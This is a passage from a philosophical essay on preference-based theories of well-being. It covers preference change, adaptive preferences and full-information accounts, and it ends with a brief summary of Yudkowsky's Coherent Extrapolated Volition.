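| 1 | Being Neil, as an academic | Being Olga, as a banker |
| 2 | Being Olga, as an academic | Being Neil, as a banker |
| 3 | Being Olga, as a banker | Being Neil, as an academic |
| 4 | Being Neil, as a banker | Being Olga, as an academic |

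Olga ranks both academic lives first, and Neil ranks both banking lives first. But they agree that it is better to be Olga as a banker than Neil as a banker, and better to be Neil as an academic than Olga as an academic.

Olga prefers her life as an academic to her life as a banker, so Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker. By unanimous agreement, Olga the banker is better off than Neil the banker. Neil prefers his life as a banker to his life as an academic, so Neil the banker is better off than Neil the academic. By unanimous agreement, Neil the academic is better off than Olga the academic. These four comparisons form a circle, so no consistent ranking of well-being can fit them all.

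Harsanyi's principle of acceptance would prevent this, because it requires Olga to rank Neil's possible lives as Neil does, so she couldn't put Neil the academic above Neil the banker. The principle resembles Conditional Reflection in that it requires my preference about being another person to follow that person's own, and it is open to a similar objection. Rabinowicz's sadist example shows that I can know what I would want in another position and still hope that I wouldn't get it there. Olga may likewise think so little of a banker's values that she would rather they went unsatisfied if she had them. Greaves and Lederman find no mistake in her reasoning or her information, and conclude that the principle is false on any ordinary understanding of rationality.

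A defender could reply that rational people prefer whatever they know to be better, and that what is better for Neil depends on Neil's preferences. Olga would then have to accept his ranking of his own lives. But if she and Neil can still rationally disagree about whether it is better to be her or him, neither counts as better off, and most comparisons between people disappear again.

The defender could keep those comparisons by saying that preferences are fully rational only if they match the facts about who is better off. Everyone's rational preferences would then agree. But the theory would be circular, because it was supposed to explain those facts in terms of people's rational preferences. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those whose mathematical beliefs are true.

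They suggest two other ways to compare people by their preferences. One is to compare places in each person's own ranking, so that Olga's third-best option counts as good for her as Neil's third-best is for him. This is simple, but it assumes that everyone's ranking covers the same range of well-being. The other is to treat strength of desire as a basic fact that can be compared between people, as we seem to do when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. We could then say outright that the teacher's wish to cycle has a strength of 4 and John's objection a strength of 3. But both proposals start from what each person wants, and Greaves and Lederman's own model assumes that this stays the same. They know of no satisfactory way to assess the whole life of someone whose fundamental preferences change.

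## Whose verdict counts when a choice changes what the person wants?

Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school. If he went, he would become a successful banker, lose his love of art, and come to care about competing in finance. On a scale from 0 to 1, he now rates that life, including the banker's tastes, at 0.3, but he would rate it at 1 once he was living it. Voorhoeve uses this example in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* to ask which rating shows how well off Paul would be as a banker.

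### How Paul rates his possible lives

Voorhoeve builds the scale from lotteries, using von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. Paul starts with the best and worst combinations of career and tastes open to him. By his present standards, it would be best to succeed as an artist and still love art, and worst to struggle as an artist with the tastes of a banker. He rates these lives 1 and 0. To rate any other life, he imagines a lottery between these two and finds what chance of the best life would make him indifferent between the lottery and the life he is rating. That chance is 80 per cent for his present life and 30 per cent for the successful banker's life, so he rates them 0.8 and 0.3.

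With a banker's tastes, Paul would build a new scale in the same way and put the successful banker's life at the top. Both scales run from 0 to 1 only because Voorhoeve sets their ends there. Anyone who ranks the banker's 1 above the artist's 0.8 assumes that the best life is equally good, and the worst life equally bad, by either set of tastes. Comparisons between different people can rest on a similar assumption, which is not obviously safer when comparing one person at two times.

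Voorhoeve calls Paul's preferences "limited" if they compare situations in which his tastes stay the same. Paul would rather struggle as an artist than succeed as a banker who still longed to paint, and this preference would be enough to decide his choice if working in a bank did not change his tastes. His extended preferences also cover lives in which he has different tastes. Two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes have the same limited preferences about dinner, but their extended preferences differ if only one of them would swap his taste for food for a taste for music.

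A change in limited preferences alone causes little difficulty. Voorhoeve imagines a woman who cares only about pleasure and plans to celebrate her birthday at a fish restaurant. If she comes to like steak better before then, she should book a steak dinner instead, since it will give her more pleasure. Her view of what makes a dinner worth having hasn't changed. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) gives a similar example of someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a steam train at ninety. But he doubts that every change is like this. When he considers adopting a child, he can't find anything that he would want equally before and after becoming a parent and that would explain both sets of preferences.

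Voorhoeve argues that a preference-based measure of welfare should use extended preferences, because people care about which preferences they have. Someone devoted to art wants to go on appreciating it, and a loving partner takes steps to keep that love alive. A person who didn't care what she valued, or who ranked her possible values by how easily she could satisfy them, would lack such commitments.

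### The artist's verdict or the banker's?

If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it, the banker's life scores 1 and the artist's 0.8, so business school would make him better off. This rule always matches Paul's current opinion of how his life is going, but it gives no weight to his present interest in what he becomes. A studio, or friends who keep his love of art alive, would count as good for him only if they led to better satisfied preferences later. A scholarship to study finance might count as better for him than a grant to paint, even though he wants the grant and dreads the scholarship.

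If we judge both lives by his present preferences instead, business school would reduce his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But suppose that after he has gone, somebody offers to give him back his old tastes and his old life. Paul the banker thinks his life could hardly be better and wants nothing to do with the offer. It would be a great improvement by the artist's standards, but we would then be judging him by values he no longer holds.

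Asking which preferences the person would prefer to have doesn't help because, as Pettigrew points out, these higher-order preferences often change together with the others. The artist is glad to have an artist's preferences, but he would be glad to have a banker's if he were a banker.

One compromise is to average the two verdicts, weighting each by how long Paul holds that set of preferences. Voorhoeve supposes that Paul has an artist's preferences for thirty years and then a banker's for ten. The artist's verdict would get three-quarters of the weight, so evening classes that revived Paul's taste for art would count as improving the banker's life, even if the banker saw no value in them. Voorhoeve concludes that any measure based on preferences will have serious drawbacks. He admits that he hasn't examined every possible compromise, so his conclusion is well supported but not proven.

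### A list of recognised goods

Voorhoeve argues against a proposal by the philosopher Richard Arneson for measuring welfare in questions of justice. Arneson equates a person's welfare with the satisfaction of the preferences she would have on her own behalf after ideal deliberation. The proposal seems to respect each person's view of her own good without requiring the state to take a view of its own. But if Paul's view can change, no measure of this kind can fully respect both what he thinks now and what he would think later.

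Voorhoeve therefore suggests a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise. It includes health, leisure, wealth, job satisfaction, the development of one's abilities, life with family and friends, and success in one's main endeavours, whether that means making a good painting or a good business deal. He would also include conditions that help people keep or develop the tastes they want to have, so the artist's studio would be given some weight.

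The drawback is that everyone's life is judged by the same list with the same weights. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty would score lower for having no money, even though he considers poverty part of a good life. Voorhoeve replies that measures based on preferences can't fully respect people's views of their own welfare either, so a list may come as close as any measure can. He also considers a list neutral because it doesn't assume that any one view of the good life is correct.

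This is plausible for the contents of the list, but the weights are harder to defend as neutral. If wealth counts for much more than job satisfaction, Paul may be better off as a banker even if he would enjoy his work more as an artist, and if the weights are reversed, he may be better off as an artist. People disagree about how much money matters compared with satisfying work, so whoever sets the weights has to take a side.

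### Do past desires count?

When he was young, Derek Parfit wanted more than anything to be a poet, but he later lost the desire. In a passage from 1984 that Pettigrew (2018) quotes in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Parfit asks whether his old desire gives him a reason to write poems now. He had wanted to be a poet whether or not the desire lasted, so he can't dismiss it simply because it is gone. Hare asked a similar question about someone who longed as a boy to drive trains and is unexpectedly offered the job just as he is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature.

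Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Parfit and James Griffin tested this view with a deathbed case. In Pettigrew's version, a man has been an atheist all his life and valued facing death without the comfort of religion. As he lies dying, he is terrified and wants a priest. If only present and future desires count, he should send for one, and many people find that hard to accept.

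Pettigrew doesn't think the case shows that past desires count. He suspects that the dying man still has his old values and is merely tempted to act against them, as someone who values her health may be tempted by a box of chocolates. He imagines another atheist, who is moved to convert by Michelangelo's *Pietà* in Rome and is then fatally injured on the way home. Few people would object if she called a priest, even though she too was an atheist for nearly all her life. The comparison suggests that we object to the man's choice because we doubt that he has really changed.

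Pettigrew gives weight to past desires when someone benefits from sacrifices her earlier self made. Suppose a young man goes without holidays for ten years to save for a year of writing poetry. At forty he has the money but no longer wants to write. On this view, he may owe his younger self something, much as he might owe a grandmother who had paid for his education. But the grandmother was somebody else, which weakens the analogy. If the young man and the forty-year-old are the same person, he can perhaps release himself from the debt.

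### Regretting either choice

Consulting one's future preferences can also give conflicting advice. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) considers someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries, and prefer being married if she stays single.

| What she does | How she then rates marriage | How she then rates being single |
|---|---|---|
| Marries | 7 | 9 |
| Stays single | 6 | 4 |

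Bykvist holds that a person's feelings about a life count only if she has them while leading that life. On this view, the woman should marry, because she would rate marriage 7 as a married woman and single life 4 as a single woman. The 9 she would give single life as a married woman doesn't count, because she would not have those tastes if she were single.

Bykvist raises a deeper problem in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. He argues that we risk incoherence if we let a person's preferences determine what is better for her but her desires determine what is good for her. One of Pettigrew's examples can illustrate how this might happen. One pill makes me love both lemon sorbet and chocolate ice cream, but the ice cream more. Another makes me hate both, but the ice cream slightly less. A cafeteria offers the first pill followed by sorbet, or the second followed by chocolate ice cream.

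If desires determine what is good, the sorbet would be good for me and the ice cream bad. But with either pill I would prefer ice cream to sorbet, so if preferences determine what is better, the ice cream would be better for me. Something bad would then be better than something good. Judging each option by how I would feel about the dessert I actually eat avoids this result, and implies that I should take the sorbet.

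Under the same approach, Paul should go to business school, because he would rate the banker's life at 1 while living it and the artist's life at only 0.8. The approach works well for someone with no strong view about which tastes to have, but it doesn't address Paul's objection that he doesn't want to become that kind of person.

### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group that has to make a joint decision. The present self uses its own beliefs, because well-founded beliefs should already take account of what the other selves think. Its values are different. If the present self went only by what it values now, a later self who had to live with the result could complain. Pettigrew therefore averages the values of all the selves, giving some more weight than others:

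V(a) = sum over all outcomes s of P(s) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)]

Here a is an option, and P(s) is how likely the person now thinks outcome s is if she chooses a. U₁(s), U₂(s) and so on are the utilities that her selves at different times assign to s. The weights, α₁, α₂ and so on, add up to 1 and may differ between outcomes. She should choose the option with the highest V.

In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She currently values conformity only slightly more than independence. Police work offers very little independence and conservation offers some, so conservation suits her better. But she has read that police officers tend to become more conformist, and she expects to love the job once she has changed. For simplicity, Pettigrew gives her three selves and makes the outcomes certain, so the formula needs no probabilities.

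| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self | Average with equal weights | Average if the future self has a weight of 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 | 7⅓ | 5.2 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the weights are equal, she should join the police. If the future police officer has a weight of only one-fifth, she should choose conservation. The verdict changes at a weight of one-quarter.

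The formula covers both ways of judging Paul. His future self has a weight of 1 if only what he would want later counts, and 0 if only what he wants now counts. If we ignore his past and assume he would still rate the artist's life at 0.8 if he remained an artist, that life scores 0.8 whatever the weights. With equal weights, the banker's life scores (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65, so he should stay an artist. He should go to business school only if his future self has more than five-sevenths of the weight.

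### Who sets the weights?

Pettigrew rejects the idea that equal weights are required. Aneri's figures could also describe someone in an oppressive society. She rates the society at 2. She could campaign for reforms that would raise her rating to 6, or she could teach herself to approve of the society as it is and come to rate it at 18. Under equal weights, she should learn to love oppression even though she could have reduced it. Pettigrew calls some conclusions of this kind "monstrous".

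He considers giving no weight to a future self with impermissible values, but that wouldn't cover milder cases. A banker's tastes are permissible, yet we might say an artist had sold out if he gave up his own values for them merely because they would be easier to satisfy.

Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present one, through shared values as well as shared memories and beliefs. He takes the idea from Parfit, who imagined a young Russian nobleman arranging to give his future estates to the peasants. The nobleman fears that he will lose his ideals, so he makes his wife promise never to let him cancel the gift. Years later he asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, and that the older man can't release her from the promise because in an important sense he is not the person she made it to.

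A less dramatic example is Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that when he retires he will want the money for something else. Pettigrew thinks he should make the commitment. If the weights depended only on the passage of time, a sufficiently greedy older Fernando could always outweigh the younger one. If they depend on how close the two selves' values are, the older Fernando loses influence as he becomes greedier. That protects the younger man's ideals, but it also gives a future self less weight the more strongly he objects to the commitment.

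Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that the formula requires only that the weights add up to 1, so by itself it gives Fernando no guidance. In her reversed version of the case, Fernanda would now like to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits, but knows that when she retires she will want to give it to charity. If closeness sets the weights, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to give her later self more weight because its values are morally better, and the formula allows that too. Pettigrew himself says he offers considerations to reflect on and very few strict rules, and Burri doubts that any decision theory could do much better.

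Her proposal would help Fernanda, but it makes the calculation depend on judging which preferences are worth having. Someone who can judge that has less need to average preferences.

### Changing the desire instead of the world

If only the amount of satisfaction matters, there are two ways to increase it. The teacher can drive to the department because John and Mary dislike waiting, or he can cycle while the secretary somehow makes them both love sitting in corridors. If John's -3 and Mary's -2 become +3 and +2, the sum in favour of cycling is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. With the original preferences, the sum in favour of driving is only 1.

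In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke argues that changing a person's desire is sometimes right. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents can't give her what she wants, but they can encourage an interest in painting. If one partner wants a honeymoon by the sea, the other wants the mountains, and they can afford only one trip, it would help if either changed their mind.

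Zinke also imagines a machine that deletes every unsatisfied desire and creates the strongest possible desire for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, people connected to the machine passionately want it to be even. Everyone is completely satisfied, though nothing else in the world has improved. In Parfit's more modest example, someone injects you with an addictive drug, and you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which he always supplies. You now have many more satisfied desires, but it is hard to believe that he has made you better off.

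An obvious objection is that people don't want anyone to tamper with their desires. Zinke replies that the machine could remove that wish first. She then suggests that we should satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only when we can't satisfy them. This rule works well for the singer and the machine. But she can't find a reason for it within preference utilitarianism, because it seems to depend on the value of autonomy, or of being the author of one's own preferences. A utilitarian who cares only about the amount of satisfaction has no reason to start with the preferences people happen to have.

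### Is it the satisfaction that matters, or the thing wanted?

A different account of what preference utilitarians value might supply that reason. *Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg 1996) distinguishes two versions of the theory. On the satisfaction version, which Österberg defends, intrinsic value lies in people getting what they want. On the object version, which Rabinowicz defends, it lies in the things people want for their own sake.

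Suppose people want the rainforest to survive, and not merely because it is useful. They get what they want if and only if it survives, so the two versions seem to agree. But they give different answers about an imagined case in which nobody cares about the forest. On the satisfaction version, its survival would then have no value unless it satisfied some other desire. The object version uses the preferences people actually have about that imagined case. If we now want the forest to survive even if we stopped caring about it, its survival would be valuable there too, so Zinke's machine would not make it harmless to cut the forest down.

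Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens* ("Value Based on Preference"), connects the versions with two pictures of the ideal utilitarian. One is a benevolent spectator, who wishes others well without necessarily wanting what they want. The other is a participant, who identifies with others and takes over their preferences, as Hare's teacher does. If I take over your wish to save the forest, I come to want the forest saved, and I can want this without wanting your satisfaction.

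Rabinowicz also argues that the satisfaction version misdescribes people's aims. Someone curious about the theory of relativity wants to understand it, and may not care about having one more satisfied desire. If people wanted nothing except the satisfaction of their desires, they would have no other desires to satisfy. He finds it hard to see why getting what we want should be the only thing of value if nothing we want has any value.

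Critics reply that the object version isn't utilitarian. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) observe that it could imply that a world with no sentient beings is valuable if actual people prefer such a world to exist, though such a world has none of the lives whose quality utilitarians usually care about. Van Roojen (1996) adds that the theory could recommend frustrating everyone in an imagined society because people in the actual world have different tastes. Both see the object version as using preferences to find out what is valuable, whereas utilitarians use them to find out what is good for people.

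Rabinowicz's participant takes over only the preferences of actual people. Rabinowicz admits he doesn't quite know how to argue for this restriction, but thinks that identifying with every possible person would produce so many conflicting perspectives that they might cancel out. Conditional Reflection counts against this restriction. If I know that I would want the forest felled in some hypothetical case, the principle implies that I prefer felling it in that case. The object version can keep its original verdict only if the principle has exceptions, and Rabinowicz's example of the sadist suggests that it does.

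Giving priority to actual preferences helps with the case of the machine, but it doesn't settle what Paul should do. If he remains an artist, he never has the banker's preferences, so they don't count. If he goes to business school, they become as actual as his present ones, and we again have to decide how much weight to give each set. Whether he chose well could then depend partly on which choice he made.

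### Preferences adapted to deprivation

Voorhoeve leaves aside changes caused by coercion, oppression or unduly limiting circumstances, because these might discredit a person's later view of her own welfare. But such cases matter a great deal to anyone who adds up preferences in practice. Suppose a village has no school for girls, and the council can afford either to open one or to repair the road. A woman who grew up there says she has never wanted an education. She rates the strength of her preference for the road at 3 and for the school at 0.

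There is good reason to hesitate before using that 0, because she may have learned not to want what she could never have. In that case, the lack of a school produced the preference that now counts against building one. People in worse circumstances may ask for less, and a council that simply added up preferences would give the most to those who had learned to expect the most.

The methods for dealing with Paul's two conflicting sets of preferences don't help her, because she has always felt the same way and expects to go on doing so. Judging by her earlier preferences gives the same answer as judging by her later ones, and so does Pettigrew's average, whatever the weights. The object version doesn't help either, because she doesn't value schooling for its own sake. Other people may want it for her, but then the council would be acting on their preferences about her life.

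If the council ignores her answer, she can accuse it of paternalism for telling her that she is wrong about her own life. It would also be using evidence that it would seldom use against the rich, whose upbringing shaped their tastes too. Adapting to circumstances can also be sensible, as it is for the teenager who gives up singing for painting, or a dialysis patient who takes up chess when she can no longer swim.

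Some philosophers therefore look at how the adaptation happened. Zinke mentions proposals by Jon Elster and Luc Bovens that distinguish deliberate from unconscious adaptation, and one by Donald Bruckner based on whether the person endorses her new preference on reflection. The chess player's preference would pass these tests. But so could a preference that someone formed by knowingly resigning herself to an injustice, and the woman in the village might endorse her view because she has adapted so thoroughly.

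The council can avoid some of the paternalism by separating how well off she is from who decides for her. It can count her lack of schooling as a disadvantage, as it would be on Voorhoeve's list, without forcing her to attend classes. But if it builds the school, it will have spent the money she wanted for the road, so it still owes her an explanation of why her answer didn't decide the matter.

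## Would fully informed preferences stay fixed?

The council might tell the woman in the village that it chose the school because she would have wanted one if she had known what education was like. A person's idealised preferences are the ones she would have if she were fully informed and reasoned faultlessly. Many philosophers have thought them a better guide to her good than her actual preferences. They also seem likely to be more stable, since someone who already knows everything relevant can't change her mind by learning something new.

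*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) uses some examples to show why the idea is attractive. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns it contains poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses that desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In both cases, the information seems to have improved the desire. But the thirsty man still wants a drink, so he has only corrected a mistake about means. To help with the woman in the village, information would have to change what people want for its own sake.

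### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt set out cognitive psychotherapy, the test of desires that Hare later borrowed. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt took from psychologists only the finding that people's desires can change when they confront relevant facts, and did not mean any particular school of therapy.

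The procedure starts with something a person wants for its own sake, which she checks by ignoring whatever it might lead to and seeing whether she still wants it. She then repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may influence her through prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments. Brandt even excluded relaxation techniques, because he wanted only facts and logic to affect the result. He calls a desire rational if it would survive this procedure or be produced by it, and irrational if the procedure would extinguish it.

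Suppose the woman in the village has no wish for schooling partly because, as a small child, she saw a teacher hit a pupil. Under Brandt's procedure, she would repeatedly picture ordinary lessons and what it is like to read a letter without help. Nobody would tell her that education is good. If she came to want schooling for its own sake, Brandt would count the new desire as rational, and the council could use it in place of her 0.

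She might also feel just as she did before. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that no amount of information removes them, and he classed these desires as rational. Sennett objects that this would count as rational a compulsive eater's desire to keep eating when he fully understands the danger, and an alcoholic's desire to keep drinking after losing his job and family. He suggests a third category for desires that facts neither weaken nor strengthen. This category seems to describe the alcoholic's desire more accurately, but it wouldn't help the council, because the woman's lifelong indifference to school might belong in it too.

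The book chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes the related criticism that the procedure separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational from irrational ones. Repeatedly picturing a classroom may weaken an association formed in childhood, but this is closer to conditioning than to reasoning. If so, a desire's survival shows how deeply a person learned it, not whether she has good reason to keep it.

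Brandt's procedure also doesn't guarantee stability, because it uses the information available at the time. Someone's rational desires could change whenever scientists discovered something relevant. Loeb thought that tying a person's good to the science of her day would make it implausibly relative. Without that limit, though, the person might need several lifetimes to absorb all the information.

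### An adviser who knows everything

Full information can remove a sensible desire. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know and have no wish to look. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 use this example, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, to explain why some philosophers treat the fully informed version of a person as an adviser and ask what she would want the actual person to do.

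In 1986, Peter Railton proposed a theory of this kind, in which a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they considered their present situation with full and vivid knowledge and no errors of reasoning. The adviser would want the filmgoer to look up the time, although the adviser has no need to look it up.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a problem with this. Railton's adviser can't want me to want something it would be irrational for me to want, so I must be able to come to want it rationally. Shemmer concludes that what the adviser can reasonably want for me depends on what she could reliably convey to me. Suppose the adviser knows that the woman in the village would love geometry, but can't explain it to someone who has never studied it. Her advice would then reflect what she can explain as well as what would be good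 for the woman.

Arneson's standard of welfare for public policy is another version of the idea. It requires people to deliberate in a calm mood. He described the good as "an empty basket that is filled for each individual according to her considered evaluations" (quoted by Voorhoeve). But a government can't put every citizen through such a process. Officials would have to estimate what each person would want, and their estimates might reflect their own values more than that person's.

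### What the information is for

In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should want to improve those desires first. It makes sense to put a new battery in a watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, whatever the watch showed would be correct and there would be nothing to fix. Enoch argued that people who idealise desires must likewise assume that some things are good independently of what anyone desires.

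Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the purpose of the information is to show people what their options are really like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no wish to eat it, although she would love it. Someone may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without realising that they would make each other miserable. In a sense, she wants the marriage as she imagines it. Sobel compares idealisation with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might vary the order of the flavours and have her cleanse her palate between them, and they can design the test without any view about which flavour ought to win.

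This is a good answer to Enoch about ignorance. It does less to justify Arneson's calm mood, unless agitation distorts a person's picture of her options. It also sets a high standard, because Sobel's rationale, which he takes from Henry Sidgwick, is that the idealised person has a "perfect forecast" of each option. He grants that an idealisation that can't guarantee such a forecast loses this rationale. He had himself doubted, as had Velleman (1988), Loeb and Connie Rosati, that anyone could have such a forecast of every life open to her.

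### Knowing every life from the inside

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach "unworkable". He argued that people can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can make it impossible to experience another as it would otherwise have been. In one of his examples, someone comparing all her possible first kisses would have to try each of them, but after the first she could no longer have the experience of a person who had never kissed anyone.

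He considered whether amnesia might help. The idealised person would live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all her memories at the end. Muehlhauser and crazy88 set out two of his objections to this idea. Suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, so she might judge the life from an outlook she never had while living it. The process might also drive her insane. Requiring her to stay sane would not help if nobody sufficiently like the actual person could stay sane through it.

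In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) discusses choices that change the chooser, such as between a secular and a religious life. According to Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, she thinks these choices differ in kind from a person's choice between liquorice and peach ice cream, because her tastes will be the same whichever flavour she eats. Someone deciding whether to live with sympathetic attention to others or with resolute obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change her personality so completely that she would have no independent point of view left from which to compare them.

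Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Perhaps someone could know enough about both lives without fully entering into either, as a novelist might. But this standard would be weaker than a perfect forecast, and a defender would have to explain how much knowledge is enough.

### Two orders, two answers

Suppose Ruth is choosing between joining a convent and continuing her secular life, and starts with no preference. A contented nun would favour the convent with strength 6, and someone equally contented in secular life would oppose it with strength 6. Suppose also that each time Ruth vividly imagines one of these lives, her preference moves halfway towards that of the person living it.

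| Order in which she imagines the lives | After the first life | After the second life | After many rounds in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convent, then secular life | +3 | -1.5 | close to -2 |
| Secular life, then convent | -3 | +1.5 | close to +2 |

In the first row, Ruth moves from 0 halfway to +6, which takes her to +3, and then halfway to -6, which takes her to -1.5, so she stays out of the convent. If she imagines the same two lives in the other order, she ends at +1.5 and joins, even though she has considered the same facts. Brandt's repetition doesn't remove this difference, because each further round ends with the same life as the first and pushes her slightly further towards it.

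Sobel's ice-cream testers would vary the order, which would at least reveal the problem. If toothpaste spoils whichever flavour comes first, the testers can discount its effect by having the flavours tasted in several orders, because the taster's preferences about ice cream stay the same. In Ruth's case, the order affects the preference that the test is supposed to find. Averaging the two results gives 0, but neither fully informed version of Ruth is indifferent. A defender could conclude that neither life is better for her, and that a theory of well-being doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. That is reasonable for a close choice like this one, but if the same thing happened with most major choices, idealised preferences couldn't guide us where we most need guidance.

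The halfway rule is invented, and real people may settle on a view after enough reflection. In Laurent's study, people who took a racist's perspective sometimes scored higher on racism, but this is only slight evidence that imagining other people shifts our attitudes towards theirs. Still, anyone who expects full information to produce a single answer has to assume that such effects are small or wear off.

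### Would my adviser speak for me?

Even if the adviser reached a stable view, the actual person might have no reason to care about it. In an example that Norlin takes from Rosati, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy, which the woman may lack, to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. The adviser might then want her to be more tactful, but she may care no more about this than someone who hates chocolate would care about the wishes of an imaginary self who craves it.

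This matters because, as *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* explains, people turn to desire-based theories partly to avoid judging a life by goals that are completely alien to the person living it. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel suggests that the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Someone with a single life and little time may value a friendship partly because she could have had few others. An adviser who has known thousands of lives might not value it in that way. Sobel also worried that, after experiencing much better lives, the adviser might judge the actual person's life so limited that it would be better to end it, much as someone might feel about living with severe brain damage.

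By 2009 Sobel was more optimistic, and called informed-desire theories the most plausible account of well-being available, despite these unresolved problems. He argues that a good can suit someone who doesn't yet want it. Visitors to a town ask people with similar tastes which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to reject their advice because desires based on it would be alien. Similarly, Railton connects the adviser with the actual person by requiring that the person's own motives respond when she understands her options better. This works well for restaurants, where the visitor keeps her tastes and learns where to satisfy them. But the tactless woman may need a new capacity before she can see the point of the advice.

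Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to a different part of Rosati's argument, which is that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu argues that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, the empathetic adviser represents something she already wants, but the objection remains if she has no such ideal.

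Norlin suggests a more modest theory, in which full information means everything a person is capable of knowing. The person's idealised adviser would then be recognisably herself, and would not have to live thousands of lives. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept this, since she speaks of judging a person's good when that person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. But what someone is capable of knowing changes over her life. Muehlhauser and crazy88 call Sobel's version of this problem "too many voices", because the idealised Ruth of twenty and the idealised Ruth of sixty may give different advice. For the same reason, Voorhoeve says even Arneson's idealised preferences can change.

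### Do the relevant facts include other people's lives?

John has to wait when the teacher cycles, so if full information covers everything about the ride, the teacher has to picture John's boredom as vividly as the sun and the breeze. Suppose this leads him to care about John, and his preference falls from +4 to +2. With only John waiting, the sum becomes 2 - 3 = -1 and he has to drive. A more callous teacher could picture the same scene, stay at +4 and be entitled to cycle. Idealised preferences would then be partly moral, and adding them up would lead to the double counting that Harsanyi tried to prevent.

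Another part of *Brandt's Instrumentalism* suggests that the difference between the teachers would come from what they cared about to begin with. Brandt wanted to show that people who had undergone cognitive psychotherapy would choose a utilitarian moral code for their society. The chapter attributes that choice mainly to benevolence they already had. Conditional Reflection wouldn't explain the difference, because it leaves both teachers' +4 for the actual morning unchanged.

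Leaving facts about other people out of the exercise is hard to justify by appeal to information alone. Sobel's perfect forecast is about what an option would be like as part of a person's own life, and John's boredom is not part of the teacher's life. But Sobel also says that a desire is more genuinely for its object when it responds to what the object is really like. The ride involves keeping John waiting, so a teacher who ignores this wants the ride as he imagines it rather than as it is.

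Another approach, Arneson's, is to let people consider everything and then count only the resulting preferences that concern their own good. This brings back the problem of deciding which preferences are self-regarding. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks whether a person's well-being is what we should promote when we take her into account morally. If the teacher's informed concern for John is part of what matters to the teacher, leaving it out gives an incomplete picture of what he wants.

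The best reason for excluding it is still to avoid double counting. But double counting arises only when preferences are added up, so this reason would not apply to someone who wanted to know only what was good for the teacher. The same person may therefore need one idealised preference for planning his own life and another for a utilitarian calculation.

### What humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied idealisation to humanity as a whole. He wanted to know what goal to give a future AI system far more intelligent than people, and he didn't trust its programmers to write down the right moral principles at the first attempt. He proposed that the system should predict what people would want under better conditions and act on that. Its first task would be to find out what people would want such a system to do, which might include replacing itself with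 something else.

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known. Humanity's volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together".

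The third condition goes well beyond correcting mistakes. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, when he really hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his decision, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. A perfect forecast wouldn't have been enough to exclude it, because Fred might know exactly what killing Steve would be like and still want to do it.

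The fourth condition deliberately includes the influence of other people. Yudkowsky hopes the prediction will capture the social influences that make people kinder, rather than show what each person would become by thinking alone. He mentions racial segregation on buses as something that came to horrify people within living memory, and wants the system to discover which current practices would horrify people later. Moral change is therefore part of the purpose, whereas Harsanyi tried to keep it out of the sum.

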